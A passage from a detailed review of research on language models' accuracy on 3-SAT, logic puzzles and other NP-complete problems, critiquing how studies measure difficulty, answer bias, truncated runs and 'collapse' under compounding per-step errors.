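Lin and colleagues' results give only weak support for their suggestion that the decline, which they call a "curse of complexity", reflects inherent constraints in how language models reason. On the largest puzzles, o1-preview scored 17.0% in its September 2024 version, and o1, released three months later, scored 42.5%. A limit that moves this much between two versions of a model is unlikely to be a fixed property of language models in general. However, some of o1's lead over both o1-preview and R1 may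 come from the scoring, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result.

### Many short attempts or one long one

A general-purpose model can also use more computation on a puzzle by trying it many times. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o write 128 solutions to each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%, close to the 71.4% that o1-preview reached with a single solution.

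The gain shrank as the puzzles got larger. GPT-4o's score rose from 19.6% to 92.9% on puzzles with between a thousand and a million arrangements, from 2.5% to 49.0% in the next larger class, and from 0.5% to 7.0% in the largest. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, solved none of the largest puzzles in 128 attempts.

With 128 attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4o solved about half of the puzzles in the third class at least once. If it had the same 2.5% chance of success in each attempt on every puzzle, it would have solved about 96% of them. Puzzles of similar size must therefore vary widely in difficulty, and on many of them GPT-4o's chance of success in one attempt must be far below 2.5%. Extra attempts help little on puzzles that a model almost never gets right.

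Lin and colleagues used the known answer to pick the right solution from the 128, and they describe the resulting score as an upper bound. When they instead combined the solutions by majority vote, GPT-4o reached only 38.0% with 32 attempts and 37.6% with 128. Using another model to rate the solutions gave 33.9%. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its own answer gave 33.0%, and asking a second time lowered the score to 32.1%.

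For these puzzles, though, a short program could find any correct solution among those proposed without being given the answer, because only one arrangement satisfies all the clues and the program could test each proposal against them. GPT-4o could therefore realistically reach the 69.1% with such a program, provided that the clues are in a form the program can read.

Repeated attempts also use many tokens to reach that score. GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens per solution, so 128 solutions took roughly 70,000 tokens. o1-preview scored slightly higher with about 5,700 tokens per puzzle, including its hidden chain of thought. One likely reason is that a model can use earlier dead ends to guide the rest of a long chain of thought, whereas 128 separate attempts may repeat the same mistake many times. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

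### Solver conflicts and the length of the chain of thought

The number of arrangements doesn't measure how useful the clues are. The three-house puzzle above requires no guessing because each step follows from the last, and a much larger puzzle can be just as direct if its clues fix many positions outright.

Lin and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty by solver conflicts. They ran Z3, a widely used solver with clause learning, 32 times on each puzzle and averaged the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction. Most of the models performed poorly once the average exceeded about 20.

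The number of conflicts also correlates with how much o1-preview wrote. OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought but reports its length. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict, so a puzzle with 15 conflicts took about 6,000 tokens. Above 30 conflicts, the length levelled off.

Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview had reached the limit of how much reasoning it could do at its size. The levelling-off could also have come from its training or from a limit on its output, and we cannot tell which from the token counts alone. The counts do show that on the hardest puzzles, the model's chain of thought did not grow in proportion to the search required.

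The ratio of 400 tokens per conflict is based on conflicts in Z3's search, and there is no evidence that o1-preview reached the same dead ends or spent 400 tokens on each. Puzzles with more conflicts also tend to have more houses and attributes, which would lengthen the model's text even if it never backtracked. On average, o1-preview wrote more on the puzzles it got wrong than on those it solved, probably because the ones it got wrong were harder.

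The explanations o1 gave with its answers do not settle the question either, because they were often incomplete on large puzzles. Lin and colleagues describe one type of gap in which the model rules out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a person and places him in house 3 without considering house 2. The summaries ChatGPT displayed mentioned revisiting clues and re-evaluating assumptions, which fits a search with backtracking, but they left out the reasons for each decision.

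### Formulas told as stories

Wei and colleagues tested whether models could recognise both satisfiable and contradictory conditions. They generated formulas and had GPT-4o turn each one into a story, such as one about three musicians deciding whether to perform jazz, rock, both or neither, with every clause as a condition. They then had a model translate the conditions back into a formula, and discarded the puzzle if a solver gave a different answer for the new formula than for the original. Half of the 2,100 remaining puzzles are satisfiable.

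Here is a small unsatisfiable example:

- Carol performs rock.
- Alice does not perform jazz.
- Either Bob does not perform jazz, or Alice does.
- Either Carol does not perform rock, or Bob performs jazz.

Carol performs rock, so by the last condition Bob has to perform jazz. Then Alice has to perform jazz too, which violates the second condition.

R1's accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew, from 96.5% on the easy ones (4 to 19 clauses) to 88.6% on the medium ones (20 to 30) and 77.5% on the hard ones (31 to 50). The decline was gradual partly because a model can guess. If R1 solved some puzzles and guessed on the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it would have solved about 93% of the easy puzzles, 77% of the medium ones and 55% of the hard ones. That decline is twice as steep as the published one, but still gradual.

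The kind of formula may also make the slope gentler. The puzzles average 35.8 variables but only 20.6 clauses, or about 0.6 clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas this sparse are almost always satisfiable, so the contradictions in the unsatisfiable puzzles must come from a different structure. In the musicians' puzzle, short clauses lead to a contradiction without any guessing. If many of the larger puzzles are like this, the extra clauses mainly give the model more text to read to find the few conditions that matter, and a larger puzzle doesn't necessarily require a longer search.

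R1 and o4-mini had almost the same overall accuracy on the hard puzzles, but R1 did better on the unsatisfiable ones (83.6%, against 71.4% on the satisfiable ones), while o4-mini did better on the satisfiable ones (91.1%, against 65.0% on the unsatisfiable ones). GPT-4o answered "satisfiable" most of the time, so it was right on 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones, or 50.0% overall. Wei and colleagues argue that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because a model has to rule out every assignment. R1's results do not fit that explanation, and a preference for one of the two answers could account for much of the difference between the two kinds of puzzle in the other models.

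DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.3% on the hard puzzles, only 5 points behind R1 and surprisingly good for a general-purpose model. Wei and colleagues do not say which version of V3 they used. The version matters because the one DeepSeek released in March 2025 did much better than the original on 3-SAT in tests by Yang and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the explanations five models gave, only for their correct answers, to see whether the reasoning was sound. For a satisfiable puzzle, GPT-4o extracted the model's proposed assignment and checked it against every clause. For an unsatisfiable one, it compared the explanation with a minimal set of contradictory clauses that a solver had found.

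R1 had the best result, answering 84.5% of the satisfiable puzzles correctly and giving a valid assignment for 70.3%. On the unsatisfiable puzzles, it answered 90.3% correctly and gave a sound explanation for 82.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles correctly but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. When it answered correctly, it had often only judged that the conditions looked compatible.

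People who reviewed a sample of 100 examples judged 93% of GPT-4o's assessments correct. Its main mistake was to miss part of an assignment and reject a sound explanation, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Errors on that scale could explain part of R1's 14-point gap on satisfiable puzzles, but could hardly explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 37-point gap.

### 3-SAT formulas with up to 80 variables

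Yang and colleagues tested models on 25 NP-complete problems, including 3-SAT. Their 3-SAT formulas have ten levels of difficulty, with 5, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 variables. Each formula has as many clauses as variables. Each also has at least one satisfying assignment, which the model must produce. Each model attempted 90 formulas per level.

R1 solved at least 97% of the formulas at every size up to 30 variables. Its rate then fell to 91% at 40 variables, 83% at 50, 64% at 60, 23% at 70 and 13% at 80. o1-mini's rate fell at much smaller sizes, from 67% at 30 variables to 20% at 40 and 3% at 50. With 90 formulas at each size, chance could shift a rate by about 10 points either way, so chance cannot explain the drops of more than 40 points.

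GPT-4o solved 94% of the five-variable formulas, but a random assignment satisfies about half of them. It solved 51% at 15 variables and 9% at 30. The original DeepSeek-V3 solved 78% at 15 variables and 21% at 30.

Success rates fall to near zero partly because Yang and colleagues adjusted the levels based on language models' performance, aiming for more than 90% success at level 1 and less than 10% at level 10. The shape of the curve from one level to the next is therefore of little use by itself. The problem sizes at which different models fail are more informative, because every model was tested on the same levels.

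These formulas are also very easy for a solver because they have only one clause per variable, far below the satisfiability threshold of 4.267. If the clauses are otherwise random, an 80-variable formula has about 3 × 10¹⁹ satisfying assignments on average. A random assignment works only about once in 44,000 tries, but a simple procedure finds a solution almost every time.

The procedure finds a variable that appears only without negation or only with it. If x never appears as ¬x, setting x to true satisfies every clause that contains x and doesn't affect the others. The solver removes the satisfied clauses, which usually leaves other variables that appear in only one form, and repeats the step until no clauses remain. At a density of 1, this solves nearly all large random formulas without guessing.

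The need for long searches therefore cannot explain R1's failures at 70 and 80 variables. A model that applied the procedure would need to keep an accurate record of 80 clauses and cross them out one by one. The result suggests that R1 either did not find such a method or could not carry it out reliably over a long list. R1 would presumably fail on much smaller problems near the threshold, where no such shortcut is available.

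Several of the other low scores have causes unrelated to logic. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Yang and colleagues ran on their own hardware, solved every formula with 15 variables and none with 30. They limited it to 7,500 tokens, and in most of its failures it reached the limit before finishing its answer. o1-mini, GPT-4o and the original V3 also made more formatting errors as the formulas grew.

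o3-mini's results on small formulas are odd as well. It solved 82% of the formulas at 15 variables and 72% at 20, although it had solved nearly all the formulas in the test by Balachandran and colleagues, half of which were at the threshold. The easier formulas cannot have demanded more search. One possible cause is the wording of the problem. The definition of 3-SAT that Yang and colleagues print joins the literals of a clause with "and" instead of "or", and if their prompt contained the same slip, it could have misled some models. R1's perfect scores at 5 and 15 variables show that a model could still work out what they meant.

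The March 2025 version of V3, a general-purpose model, solved 38% of the formulas at 40 variables and 28% at 50, while the reasoning model o1-mini solved 20% and 3%. V3 also wrote far more than a typical general-purpose model, producing about 32 million tokens across the whole benchmark. That was twice as many as the original V3 and almost as many as o1-mini. R1 produced 96 million and GPT-4o 8 million. The amount a model writes therefore seems to matter more than whether its developer presents it as a reasoning model, although o3-mini wrote more than R1 and solved fewer of the formulas at most sizes.

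The size at which these models fail varies across NP-complete problems. In the vertex cover problem, the model has to choose a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. R1 solved all the networks with up to 16 points, 41% of those with 28 and 6% of those with 40. In another problem, the model must find a short string that contains every string on a list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74% of the largest cases and R1 solved 13%, although R1 did better on 3-SAT. Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's lead to its handling of long inputs, since the largest of these prompts exceeded 50,000 tokens.

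### GPT-5 Pro and its contemporaries

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six newer reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability. A program checked every answer, and for satisfiability it accepted only a complete assignment that made every clause true.

All six models solved the formulas at levels 1 and 2. Most failed from level 3 onwards, giving either a wrong assignment or no complete answer. GPT-5 Pro was the exception, with a perfect score up to level 6. The other models were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and DeepSeek V3.2.

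The levels are hard to interpret because Utsho and colleagues describe them only in general terms. Level 1 involves "short reasoning chains", level 3 "moderate constraint coupling", and level 6 and above is an "extreme regime". Utsho and colleagues do not state how many variables or clauses the formulas had at any level, or how many formulas each model attempted. A perfect score could therefore rest on very few formulas, and readers cannot tell whether the level 6 formulas are larger or smaller than the 80-variable formulas that R1 failed on.

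The token budget is another source of uncertainty. Utsho and colleagues set it high enough to avoid cutting off answers at the lower levels and did not raise it for the higher ones. They classify an answer cut off by the budget the same way as one the program could not read. Some failures from level 3 onwards could therefore be due to the budget or the format, and the published results do not separate these from failures of reasoning.

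All six models received the same prompts, so their results can be compared. GPT-5 Pro was clearly ahead on satisfiability and had the highest average score across the nine puzzles, at about 80%. However, only DeepSeek V3.2, which was among the weaker models on satisfiability, solved level 6 of the Rubik's Cube puzzle.

The scale has no numbered level above 6, so the test did not reach a size at which GPT-5 Pro failed. The level-3 failures also don't show how current models would perform, because all six models date from 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones. A useful test of those newer models would have to report the numbers of variables and clauses and include formulas near the threshold, where larger formulas also require a longer search.

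## Whether a correct answer shows that the problem was solved

A model that only has to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" can be right without solving the problem. In random formulas, the right answer depends heavily on clause density, so a model that tends to give one of the two answers scores higher at some densities and lower at others. This bias can make the model's ability appear to collapse when its behaviour hasn't changed, and it can also hide a real collapse.

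### A falling score from an unchanging answer

Suppose a program prints "satisfiable" for every formula without reading it. Its accuracy at each density equals the share of formulas that are satisfiable there. With 75 variables, that share is close to 100% at density 3.5 and roughly half near 4.3. At density 5.5, a formula has about 412 clauses and, on average, 2⁷⁵ × (7/8)⁴¹² ≈ 0.05 satisfying assignments, so at most 5% of formulas are satisfiable. The program's accuracy therefore falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero across the threshold.

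Most of the 12 models that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved much like this program. In the 75-variable experiment, they generated 320 formulas at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5). They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek whether each formula was satisfiable, and to give an assignment if they answered "satisfiable". Most models were nearly always right at density 3.5 and almost never right at 5.0 and above, because they kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 (August 2025) and o1 (December 2024) stayed far more accurate at high densities, but o1 leaned towards "unsatisfiable" and was the only model with clearly lower accuracy at 3.5.

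Precision and recall, two other standard measures, have the same weakness. Precision is the share of a model's "satisfiable" answers that are correct, so even a coin flip has perfect precision when every formula in a group is satisfiable. Recall is the share of satisfiable formulas that the model identifies, so it is undefined when a group has none.

Treating "unsatisfiable" as the answer to detect only moves the problem to the other end of the density range. With that choice, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old general-purpose model, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of around 0.5, about the same as DeepSeek's reasoning model. When every formula is unsatisfiable, a model that answers "unsatisfiable" at random a third of the time scores 0.5, and one that does so half the time scores 0.67.

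Models also lean towards "satisfiable" in other tests. Wei and colleagues list this among the typical errors on their story puzzles, and *Beyond Clause Count* reports that overall accuracy often hides a strong bias towards one label. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B called 88.3% of unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas satisfiable.

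In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) found the same bias toward answering "satisfiable" in Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model. It got 52.6% of satisfiable formulas right and 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. In 80.0% of its responses to unsatisfiable formulas, it falsely claimed that a solution existed. The gap between 52.6% and 15.9% understates the bias, because a "satisfiable" answer counted as correct only if it came with a valid assignment.

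Sourav and Balwani then prompted the model to split the problem into cases, follow forced consequences, look for contradictions, and answer "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. These instructions may have improved the model's reasoning, but they also make "unsatisfiable" the default answer, which raises accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas even if the contradictions the model finds are wrong. The scoring checked only the label for these formulas, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

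### Unsatisfiable formulas at low density

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could recognise unsatisfiable formulas at densities where most large formulas are satisfiable. They generated random formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only those that MiniSAT found unsatisfiable, 70 at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. A model that judged by density would wrongly call the larger formulas satisfiable.

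Success rates fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables upwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the general-purpose models, many of which, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, failed almost completely on larger formulas.

Every formula in this test is unsatisfiable, so a lean towards "satisfiable" lowers a model's score, but a program that always prints "unsatisfiable" would score 100% at every size. The researchers tested o1 on formulas with up to 140 variables, and its results are harder to interpret because it leaned towards "unsatisfiable" in the first experiment. Its score on these formulas means little without its score on similar satisfiable ones.

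### Pairs that differ by one edit

Zhang and colleagues made each satisfiable formula by slightly changing an unsatisfiable one. They first tried negating one literal, then replacing one literal with another variable, then deleting a clause, and stopped as soon as MiniSAT confirmed that the result was satisfiable. This gave them 70 pairs at each size.

Changing a single literal can change whether a formula is satisfiable. A three-variable formula that contains all eight possible three-literal clauses is unsatisfiable. Only the clause (x ∨ y ∨ z) rules out the assignment in which all three variables are false. Changing that clause to (¬x ∨ y ∨ z) duplicates an existing clause, so the all-false assignment now satisfies the formula. Both versions have three variables, eight clauses and the same density.

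A model therefore can't tell from length or density which formula in a pair is satisfiable. If it relies on such features, it will tend to give the same answer for both formulas, which is wrong for one of them.

The satisfiable formula in each pair is also harder than a typical satisfiable formula of its density. Every assignment that satisfies it must violate the clause that the edit changed or removed, because otherwise it would also satisfy the original, unsatisfiable formula. All three of that clause's literals are false in every solution, which fixes three variables and limits the solutions to one-eighth of the possible assignments. Even a model with no bias should therefore score lower on the pairs than on ordinary random formulas of the same size and density.

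Zhang and colleagues score models on the pairs by the accurate differentiation rate, the share of pairs in which a model labels both formulas correctly. The table compares this rate with ordinary accuracy for several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Correct on satisfiable formulas | Correct on unsatisfiable formulas | Accuracy | Accurate differentiation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
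| Flips a coin for each formula | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Answers "satisfiable" at random 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Flips one coin per pair and gives both formulas that answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Recognises every satisfiable formula and 60% of unsatisfiable ones | 100% | 60% | 80% | 0.60 |

If success on one formula in a pair is independent of success on the other, the rate of getting both right is the product of the two success rates. For a separate coin flip on each formula, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general, the rate equals this product plus the covariance of the two successes. The covariance is positive if a model tends to get both formulas right or both wrong, and negative if it tends to get one right when it gets the other wrong. Flipping one coin per pair gives a covariance of −0.25, so the rate is 0.

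### Scores near 0.2

The general-purpose models' rates typically fell below 0.2 on problems with 25 or more variables. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' reasoning had collapsed, and argue that the new measure shows this better than accuracy, which stayed near 50%.

The scores suggest a collapse, but a model could score 0.2 by guessing, without being able to solve any of the pairs. A program that ignores the formulas and answers "satisfiable" at random 72% of the time scores 0.2, and one that does so 95% of the time scores 0.05. Differences between models that score below 0.25 may therefore reflect how strongly their guesses favor one answer. The small sample adds uncertainty, because a program that guesses by coin flip would usually score between 0.15 and 0.35 on 70 pairs.

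Ordinary accuracy is easier to interpret on balanced pairs, because any method that ignores the formulas averages 50%, whichever answer it prefers. If a model's accuracy is exactly 50%, it labels both formulas correctly in as many pairs as it labels both incorrectly. A model that could tell the formulas apart should get both right more often than both wrong.

On problems with 25 or more variables, the accuracy of every model except GPT-5 clustered around 50%, including that of o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Those two had higher accurate differentiation rates than the general-purpose models, but part of that lead may come from guessing "unsatisfiable" more often.

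The new measure can add little when a model has no strong bias, as a further test on graph colouring shows. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On pairs of networks with 30 points, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an accurate differentiation rate of 0.60. The rate is lower because it requires correct answers on both networks in a pair, and it reveals no additional weakness. GPT-5's recall was 76%, which together with its accuracy implies that it recognised about 78% of the networks without a valid colouring. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.78 gives 0.59, close to the reported rate. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the lower figure as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning ability.

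### GPT-5 and unfinished runs

On 3-SAT pairs with 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.79, which is about 55 of the 70 pairs, so it correctly labelled at least 79% of each kind of formula. This score is far above what guessing could achieve. At 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before timing out.

Zhang and colleagues mention the 0.35 in a caption but leave it off their graph because so few runs finished. GPT-5's curve therefore ends at 25 variables and doesn't show its decline, while the curves for o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model continue to 75.

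The published score of 0.35 probably covers only pairs in which both runs finished. If unfinished runs counted as wrong, the score could not exceed about 0.20, because a correct pair needs two finished runs. With 70 pairs and a 20% completion rate, at most about 14 pairs qualified, and five correct out of 14 would be 0.36.

On that assumption, GPT-5 solved about 7% of all 70 pairs within the time limit. With unlimited time, it could have solved anywhere from 7% to 87%, depending on the other 56 pairs. The 14 pairs it finished are also a very small sample. A 95% confidence interval for its score on pairs of that kind runs from about 0.16 to 0.61, which includes the coin-flip score of 0.25.

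The finished runs are also unlikely to be typical, since runs on formulas that need less search tend to finish sooner. Leaving out the unfinished runs therefore probably makes GPT-5 look better than it would on the full set of pairs. But counting them as wrong treats running out of time as being unable to solve the problem.

Studies differ in how they score truncated answers, which makes their results hard to compare. Es-sebbani and colleagues count truncated answers as incorrect, whereas Sourav and Balwani report them separately from complete but wrong answers. A model that often runs out of space or time could score zero by one method and quite well by another with the same output.

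GPT-5's results show that it could tell most pairs apart at 25 variables but could seldom finish at 50 under the conditions of the test. They do not show how often its reasoning would have been correct at 50, or how the stronger models that OpenAI has released since would perform.

### The same test on 2-SAT and vertex cover

Zhang and colleagues also made 70 pairs of 2-SAT formulas at each of five sizes, from 5 to 50 variables. They tested GPT-5 only on formulas with 10 or more variables, and its accurate differentiation rate was high at all of those sizes. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small formulas but dipped at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) failed on almost all pairs beyond 10 variables.

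Claude's failure on 2-SAT cannot come from the need for a long search, because 2-SAT does not require one. It recognised fewer unsatisfiable formulas as the formulas grew, which fits a bias towards answering "satisfiable". GPT-5's success on 2-SAT at 50 variables shows that it could handle the format and tell similar formulas apart at a size where it rarely finished 3-SAT problems.

The extra search that 3-SAT requires is a plausible explanation for GPT-5's difficulty, but the 3-SAT formulas are also longer. A 50-variable 3-SAT formula at density 3.75 has about 188 clauses of three literals each, while a 2-SAT formula with 50 variables has only about 50 clauses of two literals near its threshold. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of search from that of length.

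The researchers also translated the 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points can touch every link in a network. In a correct translation, the network has a small enough cover exactly when the formula is satisfiable. At 25 variables, GPT-5's accurate differentiation rate was 0.79 on the formulas but only about 0.27 on the networks, which is practically the same as coin flips would score.

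The translation makes the problem much longer. In the textbook version, each variable becomes two linked points, one for the variable and one for its negation. Each clause becomes a triangle, with a link from each corner to the point for the matching literal. A formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses becomes a network with 332 points and 589 links, and the question is whether some set of 213 points touches every link. GPT-5's drop shows that its success depended on how the problem was written, but the greater length could account for much of the drop.

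Across all models, the answers to a formula and its network agreed in 75.3% of cases. When they differed, the answer to the formula was right 73% of the time, so accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher on the formulas. Zhang and colleagues interpret the agreement as a sign that models apply stable decision rules to both versions.

A simple bias could produce the same agreement. If a model answered "yes" at random 86% of the time on both versions, its answers would match in about 76% of cases. The models also agreed 80.2% of the time between formulas and an equivalent problem about packing objects into a three-dimensional space, but the same bias could explain this. Agreement would be better evidence of stable reasoning if it were high among correct answers to unsatisfiable problems, where a bias toward "yes" would not help.

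### Why only some studies find a trough

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models do not reproduce the easy-hard-easy pattern, but Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy dipped near the threshold and recovered beyond it. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the two groups measured different things.

Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on the models' self-reported branch counts, which are unreliable, and on the share of formulas that the models labelled satisfiable. That share would not show a trough even for a perfect solver, because it would fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero as density increased and stay there. Both findings are compatible with a trough in accuracy.

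Accuracy also depends on the version of the task. Both groups asked models for an assignment when a formula was satisfiable, but Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by the label alone. Hazra and colleagues' main curve comes from the search version, in which a correct "satisfiable" answer counts only with a valid assignment. This requirement lowers scores just below the threshold, where most formulas are satisfiable but their solutions are hard to find. It cannot fully explain the dip in accuracy, though, because Hazra and colleagues saw a similar dip in the decision version.

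A larger difference may come from what a model answers when it cannot solve a formula. Suppose a model finds an assignment for 90% of satisfiable formulas far below the threshold and for 20% of those near it, and gives a default answer whenever it finds none. The table uses these invented figures to show how the default answer and the scoring change the curve.

| Density | Satisfiable formulas | Score if the default is "unsatisfiable" | Score if the default is "satisfiable", label only | Score if the default is "satisfiable", valid assignment required |
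|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Just below | 80% | 36% | 80% | 16% |
| Just above | 20% | 84% | 20% | 4% |
| Far above | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model finds assignments equally well in all three columns of scores. Its accuracy forms a trough when its default is "unsatisfiable", but falls without recovering when its default is "satisfiable". A trough is therefore not enough to show that a model searches like a solver, nor does the absence of one show that it cannot search at all.

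In the integer version, some of the general-purpose models in Hazra and colleagues' study returned an empty answer, meaning "unsatisfiable", when they gave up on a formula. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it stated in capital letters that the output must be empty if no solution exists. But in the decision version of the restaurant puzzle, every model except R1 often failed to recognise unsatisfiable formulas. The default answer can evidently vary with the wording of the task as well as with the model.

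A model can work through many formulas with ten variables or fewer, so it falls back on its default answer less often than it does at 75 variables. Small formulas also shift more gradually from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable as density rises. With three variables, a program that always answers "satisfiable" would still score 50% at a density of about 6.5, but with 75 variables it would score close to zero by 5.5. The same bias therefore makes accuracy fall gradually in one study and sharply in the other.

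GPT-5 is the best candidate for a real dip in accuracy in the 75-variable test, because it had no overwhelming preference for either answer. The share of formulas it called satisfiable fell steadily as density rose, but more slowly than the true share and at higher densities. This lag would reduce its accuracy most just above the threshold, where most formulas are unsatisfiable but GPT-5 still called many of them satisfiable. A dip there could come from a poor estimate of where the threshold lies as easily as from a failed search, and the two cannot be distinguished from the labels alone.

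## What counts as a collapse, and how small errors can produce one

Several researchers call the steep fall in reasoning models' success rates a collapse, and some treat its suddenness as evidence about how the models reason. Utsho and colleagues, for example, predict that a model that reasons algorithmically will get worse gradually as problems get harder, while one that relies on pattern matching will fail abruptly. This prediction is useful only if researchers can tell an abrupt failure from a gradual one, and if abrupt failures don't also have more ordinary causes. Small errors that accumulate over a long solution are one such cause.

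### Where a collapse begins

Utsho and colleagues place the collapse at the difficulty where the success rate falls fastest, but every declining curve has a steepest part. If a model scores 95%, 90%, 84%, 79% and 74% on five levels of difficulty, its steepest fall is the 6 points between the second and third levels. By this definition the model collapses there, although it still solves about three-quarters of the hardest problems.

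A stricter definition would require the success rate to fall from a high value to nearly zero, or to the guessing rate, over a narrow range of difficulty. This definition would exclude the example above. Whether a range counts as narrow still depends on how researchers measure difficulty and how closely they space their tests.

Utsho and colleagues order their difficulty levels but don't define the distance between them. Average success across all their models and puzzles fell most between levels 3 and 4, but this may only be because difficulty increased most there. They acknowledge that finer steps might reveal a more gradual decline and suggest that future studies estimate thresholds with a margin of uncertainty.

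The number of attempts also affects how sudden a decline looks. Their map of results shows one outcome for each model, puzzle and level: pass, fail or "collapse", which here means an incomplete or unreadable answer. If each outcome comes from a single attempt, a model's score at any level can only be 0% or 100%, and even a very gradual decline will look like a sudden drop. With 90 attempts per level, as in the 3-SAT test by Yang and colleagues, chance affects the score much less.

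All-or-nothing scoring also makes the fall steeper. Suppose a model's assignment has a 1% chance of violating each clause, independently of the others. The model would solve 82% of formulas with 20 clauses, 45% of those with 80 and 13% of those with 200, even though it would satisfy 99% of the clauses on average at every size. All-or-nothing scoring is right for satisfiability, because an assignment that violates one clause is not a solution. But a drop in the score does not show that the model has become worse at satisfying each clause.

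### One error in a thousand steps

The same multiplication applies to the steps of a solution. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets a chain of L steps right with probability p^L. With p = 0.999, the chance of success is 90% at 100 steps, 37% at 1,000 and less than 1% at 5,000.

The number of steps can also grow much faster than the problem. Suppose, for illustration, a search takes 10 × 2^(n/5) steps on a formula with n variables, so the number of steps doubles with every five variables added.

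| Variables | Steps | Success if 1 step in 1,000 goes wrong | Success if 1 step in 10,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 25 | 320 | 73% | 97% |
| 35 | 1,280 | 28% | 88% |
| 50 | 10,240 | 0.004% | 36% |

In each column, the model's error rate per step is the same for every problem size. Cutting that rate to a tenth lets the model complete chains ten times as long, but this only moves the drop in accuracy to problems with about 17 more variables.

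Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal version of this argument in *Faith and Fate*. If a task combines n operations, each with an independent error rate ε, the chance of a wrong result is at least (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × (1 − c), where c allows for faulty intermediate results that happen to give the right answer. They concluded that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, will fail rapidly as such tasks grow.

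As Dziri and colleagues note, the result applies to any accurate but imperfect method, so it would also apply to a person who follows a correct algorithm but occasionally slips. A sudden fall is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues use p^L to explain why long puzzles should produce a sharp drop, but this is hard to reconcile with their prediction that algorithmic reasoning declines gradually.

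### A cliff on one axis and a slope on another

When p^L is plotted against the number of steps, it falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off, so defining a collapse by the steepest fall would place it at the easiest problems. When the same success rates are plotted against the number of variables in the table above, they stay high at first and then plunge. With an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, the steepest fall comes at about 33 variables, where the search takes about 1,000 steps.

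Comparing chain lengths avoids this ambiguity. For any constant p, success falls from 90% to 10% when the chain becomes about 22 times as long, because ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 22. This ratio allows a rough check against real results.

In the test by Yang and colleagues, R1 solved 91% of formulas with 40 variables and 13% of those with 80. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its solutions to the larger formulas would have to be about 22 times as long to explain this drop. On the same assumption, o1-mini's solutions would have to be 19 times as long to explain its drop from 92% at 20 variables to 20% at 40. Chance could have exaggerated these figures, but with 90 formulas per size, R1's solutions would still have to be at least about eight times as long.

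Those formulas had only one clause per variable, and a simple procedure solves nearly all of them without guessing. Even a wasteful version that reread every clause after each assignment would take only about four times as many steps when the formula doubled in size. A constant error rate on a sensible method therefore cannot explain the drop. The models may have used a much longer method, made errors more often as their output grew, or failed for another reason, such as running out of space.

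### Errors that models correct

The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to go wrong, and that one error ruins the result. An objection to the last assumption is that reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back to fix them.

Correcting errors does not necessarily change the shape of the curve. If a model makes one error per 1,000 steps and corrects 90% of them, it leaves one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps, which gives the last column of the table. The curve still falls, but later, as long as a fixed share of errors goes uncorrected.

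Stronger correction can postpone collapse almost indefinitely. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that a system that makes one error per 1,000 steps will fail on a task with many thousands of steps. They demonstrated a remedy on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves.

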